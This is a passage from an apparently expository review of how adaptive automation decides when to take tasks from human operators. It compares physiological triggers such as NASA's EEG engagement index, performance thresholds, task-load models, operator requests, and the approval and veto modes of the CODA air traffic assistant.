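Kostenko's method needs a prescribed strategy for every task. The group's later work adds a second measure of adaptive behaviour, based on how far ahead an operator is thinking. It uses four modes of cognitive control that the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described in 1993. In *Cognitive Control Modes and Mental Workload*, Rauffet, Said and colleagues (2020) looked for these modes in 20 male students managing a simulated aircraft's fuel. The students had to keep two tanks close to 2,500 units, and always between 2,000 and 3,000, while pumps broke down.

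| Mode | How the operator works | Sign in the fuel task |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Has plenty of time and plans for several goals | Stays within the limits and builds up a large margin in at least one tank |
| Tactical | Applies known rules to a few goals | Stays within the limits with smaller margins |
| Opportunistic | Has just enough time and follows whatever stands out | Lets a tank fall slightly below 2,000 before acting |
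| Scrambled | Has almost no time and acts more or less at random | Lets a tank go well outside the limits |

Each student did the fuel task alone, then with alarms to watch, and then with a target to track. Each time, the first three minutes were easier, and a long pump failure made the fuel task harder for the next four. Control was tactical in 26 of the 56 easier periods and strategic in 23. Only three of the 26 tactical cases stayed tactical when the pump failed. Nine became strategic, and the other 14 became opportunistic or scrambled. Strategic control was much more stable, with 19 of 23 cases unchanged.

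The students' brains used less oxygen-rich blood in tactical mode than in the other modes, at most of the points measured on the forehead. The researchers conclude that tactical control is the most efficient, since it gives satisfactory results for the least effort. This finding also supports combining measures. Oxygen levels were higher in both strategic and scrambled mode, although students in strategic mode were managing the tanks well and those in scrambled mode had lost control of them. A system that relied only on the brain signal might interrupt someone who was planning successfully.

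This result calls for caution because 26 of the 29 tactical periods were easy, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the mode from the effect of the task. The students were also novices. The researchers identified the modes entirely from the main task, so a student who kept the tanks in order by neglecting the alarms would still have counted as strategic or tactical. Because the tank levels are also the measure of performance, this coding is not really an independent measure of behaviour.

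*Cognitive control and mental workload in multitasking* (Rauffet, Moga and Kostenko, 2024) used a more detailed method to identify the control mode. Its 17 participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick while doing one to three other tasks. The researchers classified each 30-second window by the time spent off target and the size of the joystick movements. Small corrections with no time off target counted as tactical control, while large movements and more than five seconds off target counted as scrambled control. Nobody showed strategic control. Scrambled control made up 10% of windows when participants only had to track the target and watch for alarms, and 49% when they had all four tasks.

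Pupils were generally narrower in tactical than in scrambled mode, even when the number of tasks was the same. The researchers therefore suggest that the mode alters how strongly a given demand affects the operator's body. The effect was small, however. In the two-task baseline condition, tactical control reduced pupil diameter by 0.09 mm, while going from two tasks to all four increased it by 0.44 mm. With all four tasks, the difference between tactical and scrambled control disappeared. Pupil size may therefore be least useful for recognising the mode in the conditions where a trigger is most needed, although the mode could still be recognised from the joystick.

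These experiments also suggest that a designer cannot use one set of sensors for every job. Heart-rate variability gave no useful information about the drone task, but it fell clearly when the fuel task became harder. Oxygen levels in the brain hardly responded to that change.

### When hard effort is productive

A system that reacts to effort may interrupt people at the wrong moment. An operator working intensely could be about to solve a problem, and taking a task away or changing the display might break their concentration. Rauffet warns that a system that does not understand the context could respond inappropriately when an operator makes a large effort to overcome a problem or find a strategy.

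His answer is to interpret effort using a model of the task, and to track workload over a longer period instead of reacting to each reading. Suppose a drone fails and its operator spends three minutes working hard to send others in its place. If the system's task model included the failure, this effort would be expected. The system would have more reason to act if the effort continued after the replacements arrived, or if the operator was neglecting more and more of the other tasks.

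Hamann and Carstengerdes reach a similar view from their work on brain signals. They suggest that frontal brain activity probably indicates high workload if the pilot's heart rate is rising and aircraft data show a system failure, but fatigue if it appears after hours of uneventful flight. They add that researchers still do not know which data sources are necessary or how much weight each should have in different circumstances. These questions matter most when a system takes over tasks on its own, because it must determine whether the pilot is overloaded, tired or ill, whereas a warning light can leave the pilot to work out the cause.

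Task context helps with problems that designers have foreseen, but it helps less when something new happens, because the task model may not show that anything is wrong. An operator who abandons the prescribed strategies to deal with an unfamiliar failure would also lower *CPS*, and the decision tree would classify this as saving effort. The combined estimate could therefore be most misleading in new situations, where the operator's judgment is most valuable.

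Longer time windows also delay the response. Suppose an operator's workload jumps from level 2 to level 5, and help starts when the average reaches level 4. With a five-minute average, help starts after three minutes and 20 seconds. In the 2009 reconnaissance experiment, that would have been too late for most of the five-minute mission. A one-minute average would reach the threshold in 40 seconds, but it would also trigger help during many short bursts of useful effort.

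## The case for physiological signals as the trigger

Rauffet's combined estimate depends on a model of the work, including a prescribed strategy for every task. Researchers at NASA and the US Air Force looked for a trigger that needed less knowledge of the task. They recorded signals from the operator's brain, heart and eyes and used them to estimate when the machine should take over a task or hand one back.

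*Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) gives NASA's main reasons for using physiological signals as the trigger. A system can record these signals continuously and with little intrusion, even when the operator is only watching and there is little performance to measure. Questionnaires interrupt the work, and an extra task that tests spare capacity uses some of that capacity.

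NASA was particularly concerned about operators with too little to do. In the incident reports Prinzel describes, airline crews attributed their mistakes to boredom, complacency or lapses of attention, often when they were not tired. Such a lapse may not affect performance until something unexpected happens.

In 1996 the psychologist Mark Scerbo criticised triggers based on performance, writing that a system that used one "would be entirely reactive" (quoted in Prinzel, 2003, *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*). Physiological signals might change before performance does. *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (Russell, 2005) cites research from 1988 in which fighter pilots' physiological signals changed before their performance on a visual memory task declined. To be useful as a trigger, the signals must change long enough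 before performance declines for help to arrive.

The theory behind this view draws heavily on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 1973 proposal that people have a limited pool of mental resources whose size depends on how aroused they are. He developed the idea from experiments on pupil size and task difficulty. If arousal changes as people use these resources, physiological signals should indicate how much they are using.

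### From electrodes to action

Raw signals go through several stages before they can trigger anything. Russell's dissertation describes all of them for an operator supervising four simulated combat drones. The operator had to mark targets on radar images before each drone reached its weapon release point, while dealing with faults in the drones.

Five electrodes on the scalp recorded the electroencephalogram (EEG), the small voltages that brain activity produces there. Others recorded blinks and eye movements from around the eyes and heartbeats from the chest. A radio transmitter sent the signals to a computer, so no cables connected the operator to it.

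Blinks and eye movements also produce voltages at the scalp, which can pass for brain activity. Russell removed these artefacts with an adaptive filter. Zhang, Yin and Wang (2017), in *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, used the same kind of filter and give its formula:

*e*(*i*) = *s*(*i*) − [*h*₁*r*(*i*) + *h*₂*r*(*i* − 1) + *h*₃*r*(*i* − 2)]

Here *s* is the scalp signal, *r* is the signal from the eye electrodes and *e* is the cleaned EEG, all at sample *i*. The three weights, *h*₁ to *h*₃, set how much of the current eye reading and the two before it to subtract from *s*. The filter keeps adjusting the weights to make *e* as small as possible, which assumes that anything in *s* predictable from the eye signal came from the eyes. Each sample counts 1% less than the one after it. At 500 samples a second, a reading loses half its influence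 in about 0.14 seconds, which lets the filter adapt quickly.

Researchers who analyse a recording afterwards can also throw away the parts that muscle movements have spoiled. Russell points out that a live system can't do this, because it must produce an estimate whatever the quality of the signal.

The next stage divides the signal into time windows. Russell tried windows of one to 20 seconds and got better results with those of five seconds or more. Longer windows would normally mean fewer updates, so he used overlapping five-second windows, each starting one second after the previous one began, to get a new estimate every second. A sudden change in the operator's state still takes five seconds to fill a window.

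The computer then reduces each window to a set of features, which are numbers that summarise the signal. The Fourier transform measures how much power the signal has at each frequency, and researchers group these frequencies into bands called, from slowest to fastest, delta, theta, alpha, beta and gamma. Russell used the power in all five bands from five brain channels and two eye channels, which made 35 features. He added the time between blinks, the time between heartbeats and a measure of arousal based on how breathing affects the heart.

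A classifier used these 38 features to classify the operator's cognitive load as "low" or "high". Russell trained it on periods he had labelled low, when the operator was cruising or examining easy radar images, and periods he had labelled high, when the images were difficult. The threshold between the two states therefore depended on how he had set the difficulty of the task.

When the estimate was high, the system slowed the operator's current drone by 25%. It restored the original speed when the estimate returned to low. This gave the operator more time without taking away any part of the task.

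### NASA's engagement index

NASA used a fixed formula instead of a trained classifier. According to Prinzel, beta waves are most prominent when a person is alert and doing something demanding. Alpha waves become stronger when someone is awake but less alert, and theta waves when someone is drowsy. NASA's index combines the three:

engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

In an invented example, a participant with a beta power of 12, alpha of 8 and theta of 4 would have an index of 12 / (8 + 4), or 1.0. If beta fell to 9 while alpha rose to 10 and theta to 5, the index would drop to 0.6.

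Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, chose this formula from several candidates by using each one to control a tracking task. Participants either did the task with a joystick or watched a computer do it. The system gave tracking to the participant when the index fell and to the computer when it rose. This is a closed loop, in which the operator's measured state changes the task and the task changes the state. The feedback is negative, like a thermostat's, because it counteracts any change. The researchers also tried positive feedback, which reversed the rule.

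Comparing the two rules tests whether the index responds to the task. Suppose steering makes people more engaged and watching makes them less so. Under negative feedback, a participant whose engagement falls starts steering, becomes more engaged and soon goes back to watching, so control should change hands in short, regular cycles. Under positive feedback, an engaged participant keeps steering and a disengaged one keeps watching, so each period should last longer. If steering did not affect the index, control would change hands equally often under both rules. Of the candidate indices, beta/(alpha + theta) showed the expected contrast best.

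The study had only six participants, so *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (Freeman, 1995) repeated it with 36 students. Twelve used NASA's index, and the rest used one of two simpler indices, beta/alpha or 1/alpha. The system averaged the index over 40 seconds and updated it every two seconds. Each student completed three 16-minute trials, in which the rule alternated between negative and positive feedback every four minutes. With NASA's index, control switched between the student and the system more often under negative feedback in all three trials. The other two indices showed no consistent pattern.

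Students also tracked better under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07, about 8% lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback. Because of technical problems, these figures cover only 18 students. The comparison also favors negative feedback, because positive feedback leaves people watching when they are disengaged. The comparison cannot show that the loop improves on ordinary manual tracking or on a fixed schedule of changes.

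The improvement did not depend significantly on which index controlled the task, even though only NASA's index had produced the expected switching. With six students per index, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, but it gives little reason to think that students tracked better because the loop kept them engaged.

### Rapid switching and an untested assumption

Glenn Wilson and his Air Force colleague Christopher Russell raised two objections to NASA's approach. One was that control changed hands too often. A pilot who needed several seconds to work out what the aircraft was doing could spend much of a short turn at the controls catching up, though frequent changes may be tolerable when the task is to keep a target centred with a joystick. Zhang and colleagues also cite a flight-simulator study which suggested that frequent reallocation of tasks may itself increase the operator's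 load.

The rule in the early experiments made frequent changes likely. It responded to whether the 40-second average had risen or fallen since the previous update. A 40-second average contains 20 two-second readings, and each update adds a new reading and drops the oldest. For a simple average, this means:

new average − old average = (newest reading − dropped reading) / 20

The direction of the change depends only on whether the newest reading is higher or lower than the one from 40 seconds before, so even a tiny difference between the two could move the task. Averaging smoothed the index without making the decision to switch any steadier.

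NASA's earlier work partly answers the objection. The researchers built the loop to compare indices, and they treated frequent switching under negative feedback as a sign that an index worked. Freeman also suggested testing rules based on the index's absolute level, larger changes in it or different time windows. These rules could reduce switching, although a disengaged operator might then wait longer to get the task back. The objection is a good reason not to put the early loop in a cockpit, but it does not rule out other physiological triggers.

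The other objection was that NASA had assumed, without testing it, that the index measures engagement. Prinzel reports average values of the index, apparently from Freeman's experiment, that give this objection some force:

| Rule | Computer tracking | Participant tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | 31 | 21 |
| Positive feedback | 20 | 30 |

If steering is more engaging than watching, the index should be higher when the participant is tracking. It was higher under positive feedback but lower under negative feedback. Averaged across the two rules, the index was 25.5 whether tracking was manual or automatic. The rules themselves may have produced this pattern, since a rising index makes tracking automatic under negative feedback and manual under positive feedback. Freeman also noticed that beta power rose as much during automatic tracking under negative feedback as during manual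 tracking under positive feedback, even though negative feedback should have kept brain activity fairly steady.

The difference in switching is better evidence that the index responds to the task, but it may be responding to movement rather than engagement. Participants moved a joystick while tracking but not while watching. Zhang and colleagues note that electrodes over the centre of the head also pick up rhythms associated with movement, and one of Freeman's four electrodes was in that position.

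*A Bio-Cybernetic System for Adaptive Automation* gives NASA's interpretation some support. In that experiment, participants performed one task or several, and the system was sensitive to the increase in load. But load can be high while engagement is low, as when an overwhelmed operator gives up. A more direct test would compare the index with an independent sign of engagement, such as how quickly participants notice an unexpected fault.

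### Wilson and Russell's neural network

In 2003, Wilson and Russell used an artificial neural network to estimate operators' state in real time. Training determined the weight of each signal, so they did not have to choose a formula in advance. Seven participants worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the set of simulated flight tasks from which NASA had taken its tracking task. The network had to distinguish a baseline condition from low and high levels of difficulty.

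Its inputs were 43 features from six channels of brain activity and from the eyes, heart and breathing. *Mental State Assessment and Validation Using Personalized Physiological Biometrics* adds that the windows lasted ten seconds and overlapped by half, and that the researchers used five frequency bands for both the brain and the eye signals. If there were two eye channels, as in Russell's later system, five bands in each of the eight channels would account for 40 of the features, and the other three would be measures of blinks, heartbeats and breathing.

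A network of this kind consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the results together and converts the total, *a*, into a number between 0 and 1:

output = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*))

The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer has one unit for each condition. Because the conversion follows a curve rather than a straight line, the network can represent combinations of signals. For example, it might treat a fast heartbeat as a sign of high load only when the operator is also blinking less.

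Russell's dissertation describes the usual way to train such a network:

1. Researchers record the operator under conditions of known difficulty and label each window with its condition.
2. The network starts with random weights and produces an output for each labelled window.
3. The training program compares this output with a target, such as 0.9 for the correct condition and 0.1 for the others.
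4. Working backwards from the last layer, the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
5. The program repeats these steps until the error stops falling on a separate set of validation data. Training beyond this point would fit the network to quirks of the training data.
6. The researchers fix the weights and test the network on windows that played no part in its training.

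Wilson and Russell's network correctly identified the baseline 85% of the time, low difficulty 82% and high difficulty 86%. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. These are strong results for a real-time system, but they measure how well it recognised the difficulty of the task, which is not quite the same as the operator's remaining capacity.

An accuracy above 80% can still cause trouble if every estimate can shift control. Ten-second windows that overlap by half give a new estimate every five seconds, or 12 a minute. At 82% accuracy, about two of those 12 would be wrong. Some errors would be harmless, such as confusing the baseline with low difficulty, but others would trigger help the operator didn't need. A designer could require three "high" estimates in a row before the system acts, which would add ten seconds' delay. This choice did not arise in the 2003 experiment,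 which tested only the estimate. Wilson and Russell later used a similar classifier to trigger help for drone operators.

The same approach worked for a more realistic job. Wilson and Russell, in *Operator Functional State Classification Using Multiple Psychophysiological Features*, recorded physiological signals from seven air traffic controllers at four levels of workload in a simulator. They varied the difficulty in two ways and, testing each separately, classified between 84% and 88% of cases correctly. After they removed the less useful features, their neural networks averaged 90%.

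Russell describes one way to choose which features to remove. Researchers calculate how strongly each input affects the output of a trained network, remove the weakest, retrain the network and repeat. In air traffic control data with 108 features, accuracy stayed nearly constant as the less useful features were removed, then fell rapidly once the important ones started to be removed. Fewer features make training easier but do not always mean fewer sensors, because a single electrode supplies features in several frequency bands.

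Physiological signals might also reveal what kind of load an operator is under. Russell trained a separate network for each distinction, such as whether someone was remembering locations or verbal information. Knowing the kind of load could help a system choose which task to take over, since removing a visual search does little for someone struggling to remember radio messages. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 91% across the distinctions, so some of these networks would be much safer to act on than others.

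### Predicting performance in a simulated spacecraft

Hockey helped to develop a system of this kind. In *Real-time adaptive automation system based on identification of operator functional state*, Ting, Mahfouf and colleagues (2010) used physiological signals to predict how well the operator would perform, and changed the level of automation in response. This system fits Hockey's concept more closely than NASA's index does.

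The system used a simulation of the equipment that keeps the air in a spacecraft cabin breathable. Zhang and colleagues describe a simplified version, in which the operator looks after oxygen, air pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature. Each has its own subsystem, which normally runs automatically, but the operator must take over if the automation fails. The target ranges are narrow, and the subsystems affect one another, so opening a valve to correct the oxygen level may disturb the air pressure. Performance is easy to score by how long each variable stays within its range.

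Ting and colleagues' model had two physiological inputs, heart-rate variability and a task load index. The index is probably the EEG ratio of theta power at the front of the head to alpha power further back, not NASA's workload questionnaire of the same name. The researchers used fuzzy logic to link these inputs to the operators' best performance in the simulation. They built and checked the model with recorded data, then used its predictions in a live system, where a second set of fuzzy rules determined how much of the work to automate.

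A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a model could work. Suppose it has two rules:

- If heart-rate variability is low and the task load index is high, the operator will keep the air within range 60% of the time.
- Otherwise, the operator will do so 95% of the time.

Suppose also that an operator's heart-rate variability counts as 70% "low" and their task load index as 60% "high". The first rule needs both conditions, so it applies only as strongly as the weaker one, which is 60%. The second rule applies to the remaining 40%. The prediction is:

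(0.6 × 60%) + (0.4 × 95%) = 74%

If acceptable performance is 85%, the system would take over one of the subsystems before the air left its target range. As the operator's signals returned to normal, the prediction would rise and the system could hand the subsystem back.

Ting and colleagues report "promising improvement in performance" from a series of studies with volunteers. The phrase doesn't specify how large the improvement was, and the physiological trigger may not have caused it, since taking over a subsystem at almost any time would make the operator's remaining work easier.

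The two teams' measures also seem to conflict, because more theta power indicates less engagement in NASA's index but a higher load in the task load index. Both could be right, because theta activity at the front of the head may behave differently from theta activity elsewhere, and Freeman's electrodes were mainly towards the back. A designer would need to check what the new measure responds to before swapping one index for the other or moving the electrodes.

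Zhang and colleagues considered two inputs too few to distinguish several levels of load accurately. Their system started with 56 features, 55 from the EEG plus heart rate, and reduced them to 12. It also used earlier data to help estimate the current level, since an operator's state usually changes gradually. They trained a separate model for each of seven graduate students, who had all practised the cabin task for more than ten hours.

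The experiment followed a procedure similar to Ting and colleagues'. The students manually controlled one, three, four, four, three and finally one subsystem in successive 15-minute periods. A trigger that only counted manual subsystems would treat the first and last periods as equal, even if the student was much more tired by the end. Physiological signals could be most useful in this situation, provided the system can separate fatigue from the slow bodily adjustments that Stuiver and Mulder found.

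The models assigned about 80% of cases to the correct level out of five, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues then used the estimated levels to decide how many subsystems the operator should control, and overall performance improved. But they tested this allocation only in a computer simulation, so they could not observe how a real operator's brain and heart would respond to gaining or losing control of a subsystem.

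## The case for performance, events or the operator's own decision as the trigger

Some researchers would transfer control based on the operator's performance, events in the environment, the amount of work waiting, or a request from the operator, without estimating the operator's inner state. De Greef and Arciszewski object to relying on physiological signals alone because overload is hard to distinguish from successful effort, and because the body reacts only after workload has begun to rise, so the signals are always somewhat out of date. The signals can still be useful despite this delay if they change before performance does.

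### Performance thresholds

For a performance trigger, designers choose a measure, a minimum acceptable score and a period over which to calculate the score. They also need to know which responses are correct. An experimenter knows this in advance, but a naval officer who labels a distant ship "neutral" may not find out for hours whether the label was right.

Many experiments avoid this problem by scoring a secondary task. Veltman and Jansen cite a 1999 study in which worse performance on a secondary task could predict worse performance on the main one. De Greef and Arciszewski accept that this works in a laboratory but think adding an artificial task to a real job is unfeasible. The map task that triggered help in the 2009 reconnaissance experiment was closer to the job, but such measures can also mislead. Parasuraman and colleagues cite a 2004 study of a military map display in which people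 normally detected 79% of changes, but only 37% when something else happened on the screen at the same time, such as a window closing. A low score may therefore reflect a distracting display rather than an overloaded operator.

Performance triggers also tend to act late, which Veltman and Jansen call "chasing the facts". The delay is worst when there are few events to score. If an operator has only four events to handle in five minutes, one miss lowers the score from 100% to 75%, and the system has to wait for more events to determine whether the miss was due to chance.

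A single threshold also doesn't account for differences between people. With a threshold of 70%, an expert who normally scores 95% could fall to 75% without getting help, while a novice who normally scores 68% would get it all the time. Designers could set a threshold for each person, but they would need a record of how that person normally performs.

### Critical events

Parasuraman and colleagues describe an event-triggered air-defence design that turns on all of an aircraft's defensive measures when the aircraft begins a "pop-up" weapon delivery, a sudden climb from low level to attack. Planners can match such rules to a mission's tactics. The crew can learn the rules beforehand, so the change should not surprise them.

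An event trigger works only if someone has anticipated the event, so a rule for a pop-up attack doesn't help in an unforeseen emergency. The rule also gives a pilot who has everything under control as much help as one who is overwhelmed. Toshiyuki Inagaki developed a more flexible version, in which a probabilistic model decides whether the person or the machine should have authority when a critical event occurs.

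The simplest event is the passing of time. A system could hand a task over every 20 minutes, for example, which requires no information about the operator or the situation. But Veltman and Jansen point out that the handover may then come when the operator is halfway through a task.

### Models of task load

A task-load model estimates how demanding the work is from the work itself, such as the number of aircraft in a controller's sector, so it can trigger a handover before the operator starts to struggle. For example, the software tool WinCrew calculates workload from moment to moment using Wickens's theory that people have several separate pools of mental resources. Tasks that draw on the same pool interfere with each other more than tasks that draw on different ones.

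Designers of such a model must know how demanding each kind of task is, which varies from person to person. Veltman and Jansen add that taking extra aircraft away from a controller who could have managed them reduces the controller's situation awareness for no benefit.

Performance measures can correct some of these errors, because they show whether the predicted load is causing trouble. In *Implementing Adaptive Function Allocation*, pilots tracked a target, monitored systems and identified targets in a simulator. The study supports a trigger that combines performance with features of the mission.

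### A naval command system

De Greef and Arciszewski designed a combination of this kind for a warship's command centre, where officers work out what each nearby ship or aircraft is, decide whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, and may have to fire on it. The system keeps a record of each one, called a track, and offers two kinds of help with different triggers.

"Local aiding" deals with a single track that the operator has missed or put off. The trigger is usually a distance from the ship, used as a proxy for the time left to act. The system might step in if the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a certain range, or has not identified an aircraft by the "identification safety range". Another trigger distance is a weapon's minimum range, inside which the crew can no longer use it. Local aiding can be triggered even when the operator is not overloaded, for example because they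 were distracted or judged the track to be harmless.

"Global aiding" relieves an overloaded operator by taking over the work they can give up with the least harm to situation awareness. Its trigger starts with two performance measures. One is the number of tracks that the operator and the machine assess differently. Some disagreement is normal, but a growing number suggests that the operator's picture is out of date. The other is how long the operator takes to respond when the machine signals a disagreement. Neither measure is reliable alone, because signals are infrequent and response times vary widely.

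The trigger also uses a task-load model by Mark Neerincx, which has three sources of load:

| Source of load | Meaning | How the naval system estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Time occupied | Share of the available time spent working, which should not exceed 70–80% | Total number of tracks |
| Task-set switching | Effort of turning from one task or object to another | Number of different objects and tasks |
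| Level of information processing | How much thought each item needs | Number of unknown, suspect and hostile tracks |

The model can help explain a fall in performance. If many tracks are "pending", meaning the operator has not looked at them yet, the operator is probably short of time. If many are "unknown", the problem is more likely a shortage of data, and handing those tracks to the machine may achieve little.

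De Greef and Arciszewski first tested the task-load model with 18 students, who rated their workload on a five-point scale every 100 seconds. The three scenarios had 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. Ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. This was an easy test of the model, because the busiest scenario had almost four times as many tracks as the quietest.

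A more revealing second experiment put eight officers of the Royal Netherlands Navy through demanding scenarios of about 20 minutes each. Some scenarios involved conventional air and surface warfare, and others smugglers and a possible terrorist attack. The smuggling scenarios had more ambiguous tracks, and in them the officers left more tracks pending, responded more slowly and had more signals waiting, but did not rate their workload any higher.

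De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers kept their workload comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the extra risk. One officer said that his workload rating "should have been five for much of the time", because he had not finished the work. This lowering of goals, which Hockey's theory predicts, favours performance measures, because a system that relied on how busy the officers felt would not have detected a problem.

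The same experiment shows how a performance measure can mislead. Warfare officers left more signals waiting than their assistants did, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. The Navy trains assistants to build a complete picture of the surroundings and warfare officers to concentrate on possible threats. The officers were probably leaving the easy cases to an assistant, as they would at sea, although each person worked alone in the experiment. If the system had used the same threshold for both roles, it would have treated officers as overloaded when they were working as trained.

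Disagreements between operator and machine also don't measure performance alone, because ambiguous tracks cause more of them however well the operator is coping. The measures changed with the difficulty of the scenario, but this analysis used only runs without adaptive help, so it did not test whether the full trigger would have acted at the right moments. Officers performed clearly better with adaptive help, which relied mainly on the performance measures, than without it.

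### When the operator is adapting too

In a report for the Navy published three years earlier, Veltman and Jansen raise a more basic objection to triggers based on the operator's state. Operators already adapt to their task, as Hockey's theory describes. If the task also adapts to the operator, the two adaptive systems respond to each other and may work against each other.

Suppose an officer works harder because the number of tracks has risen from 20 to 30. The system detects the effort and takes ten tracks away. The officer relaxes, so the system returns the tracks, and the cycle starts again. The officer has to spend time catching up after each exchange, although they could have managed all 30 tracks. Alternatively, the officer might respond to the 30 tracks by ignoring the distant ones. Effort then returns to normal and the system doesn't help, even though ten tracks need attention. Requiring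 a larger change in effort before the system acts would reduce the first problem but not the second.

In the same report, Veltman and Jansen tested whether physiological signals followed the demands of the work, using data from nine naval operators in three simulated missions. Every four seconds, they scored each of seven measures of the heart, breathing and blinking as 0, 1 or 2 and added the scores. The total fluctuated a great deal and had no clear relation to the number of events in the mission. Individual measures also conflicted. For one group of officers, heart rate suggested that the third mission took the most effort, while heart-rate variability suggested that it took less. Talking may explain the conflict, because it changes breathing and so increases heart-rate variability.

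Veltman and Jansen conclude that the measures they used are unlikely to be useful for adaptive automation. This conclusion goes further than their data, because demand varied only moderately during the missions and there may have been little for the sensors to detect. The argument about two adapting systems does not depend on this experiment, but they had not tested it.

They do not reject state estimates altogether. A system could hold back unimportant messages while the operator is busy, without changing the main task. It could also step in when the operator has stopped adapting, for example when a task becomes very demanding but effort does not rise. They interpret NASA's results this way, since people with low alertness no longer adjust to the task, and giving them more to do gets them involved again. Over longer periods, the signals might show that someone has been working hard for too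 long and needs to recover.

Their objection also applies to some performance triggers. If the naval system took over distant tracks whenever an officer neglected them, the officer might learn to neglect more of them. Local aiding carries less of this risk because it deals with one urgent track and leaves the rest of the work unchanged.

### Letting the operator decide

One way to avoid two systems adapting to each other is to let the operator decide when the division of tasks should change. Operators know what they intend to do next, which a computer may be unable to work out from their actions. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes how a controller may delay an instruction on purpose, either to keep options open for the order of arrivals or because a pilot has not yet read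 back the previous one. A system that counts unfinished tasks would treat these delays as a sign that the controller is falling behind.

An operator who asks for a change also knows that it is coming and what it covers, so they are less likely to keep working on a task the machine has taken. Responsibility is clearer too, because the person who answers for the result has chosen who does the work.

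Some experimental evidence supports this view. Veltman and Jansen cite a 1991 study in which participants managed resources while doing a tracking task. They managed the resources better when they could choose when to automate the tracking than when it was always or never automated. The comparison did not include automation that a computer switched on and off, so it supports flexible automation more clearly than it supports the operator as the trigger.

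The main reply is that an overloaded operator may not ask for help, and the TNO missions provide some evidence for this. A device on each operator's wrist vibrated every 90 seconds to prompt a rating of time pressure from one to five. Operators missed ratings in 11 of 30 runs, and in seven of those the gap came during a period of high information load, such as an attack. An operator too busy to give a rating may also be too busy to reorganise their work. Drowsy operators have a different problem, since they may not realise that their attention has lapsed.

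In the second naval experiment, de Greef and Arciszewski counted a missing rating as the highest level of workload. A system could similarly treat an unanswered prompt as a reason to help, but this would again be a performance trigger. A colleague or supervisor could also request help for the operator, but de Greef and Arciszewski think that person would probably need independent measurements to support their judgment.

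Veltman and Jansen note that people generally underestimate their own capabilities, so operators who do ask for automation may switch to it too early and too often, and lose track of the situation as a result. In research from 1981, operators also needed time to adjust after moving between monitoring and controlling, even when they had started the change themselves.

### Automatic changes that the operator can override

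In a hybrid scheme, the system starts changes but the operator can reverse them. Operators therefore get help even when they are too busy to ask for it, and they can still refuse it. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (Li, Sarter and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with a simulated robotic arm. The system normally chose the level of automation, but operators could override its choice when they felt the need and had time. The study compared this arrangement with fixed automation, changes made only by the system and changes made only by the operator.

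The hybrid scheme improved performance and reduced workload in routine scenarios, and operators preferred it to the fixed and purely adaptive versions. But Li and colleagues attribute these benefits mainly to excessive use of high levels of automation in the hybrid condition, so the benefits may have come from having more automation rather than from sharing the decision well. The routine scenarios also do not show how operators would cope if the automation failed. Operators who can override the automation to refuse unwanted help can still accept too much of it.

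### Approval and veto in air traffic control

CODA, a digital assistant for air traffic controllers, is a current design based on similar ideas. Veyrié and colleagues developed its interface in a European research project. CODA handles only routine support tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code. Controllers remain responsible for every task that involves keeping aircraft apart. The boundary depends on the purpose of an action as well as its type, so CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic but not one to prevent a conflict.

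The assistant has three modes:

- **Manual.** CODA monitors the situation and provides information, and the controller allocates every task.
- **Proactive-Light.** CODA recommends taking over a task and waits for the controller to approve.
- **Proactive-Strong.** CODA starts to take over a task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto it.

Proactive-Light needs the controller's approval, so the task stays with them if they don't respond, while Proactive-Strong takes the task unless they veto the transfer. An overloaded controller may fail to approve a transfer, just as they may fail to request one. A veto avoids this problem, but a controller who misses the notification may not know that the task has moved.

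CODA chooses its mode using scores for traffic, task load and, if available, the controller's mental state. Each is low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future, and CODA takes a weighted average of the two. Suppose the present counts for 60% and the prediction for 40% (Veyrié and colleagues do not fix these weights). If traffic is medium now but will soon be high, its score is:

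(0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) = 2.4

The highest of the three scores determines the mode. If the threshold for Proactive-Light were 2.2, CODA would start recommending tasks to take over once the score had stayed above that level for a set time. It would return to Manual only when the score fell to a lower threshold, such as 1.8. The waiting time and the gap between the thresholds prevent the rapid switching that affected NASA's early loop.

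The mental-state score is optional for the first two modes, but CODA cannot enter Proactive-Strong without a sufficiently reliable one. Traffic and task load can therefore justify an offer of help, but the system needs evidence about the controller before it acts without approval. The drawback is that if a sensor fails during a busy period, CODA drops out of Proactive-Strong, and the controller has to start approving tasks again when there is little time to do so.

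The formula also gives mental state more influence than the designers seem to intend. They describe mental state as supporting a change of mode when traffic or task load is also high. But because the highest score determines the mode, a high mental-state score could change it even when traffic and task load are both low.

Veyrié and colleagues refined the design in three workshops with a total of eight expert controllers, but did not measure its effect on performance. At the last workshop, two of these experts reviewed a version with a five-second veto. They said five seconds was much too short, and that 10 or preferably 15 would be better. A longer veto delays help, though this matters less for routine tasks than it would for an approaching missile. The controllers also wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan their traffic. Another suggestion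 was to let controllers take a task back at any time until CODA has started it, which would make the exact length of the veto less important.

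## The case for acting only on a validated forecast of harm

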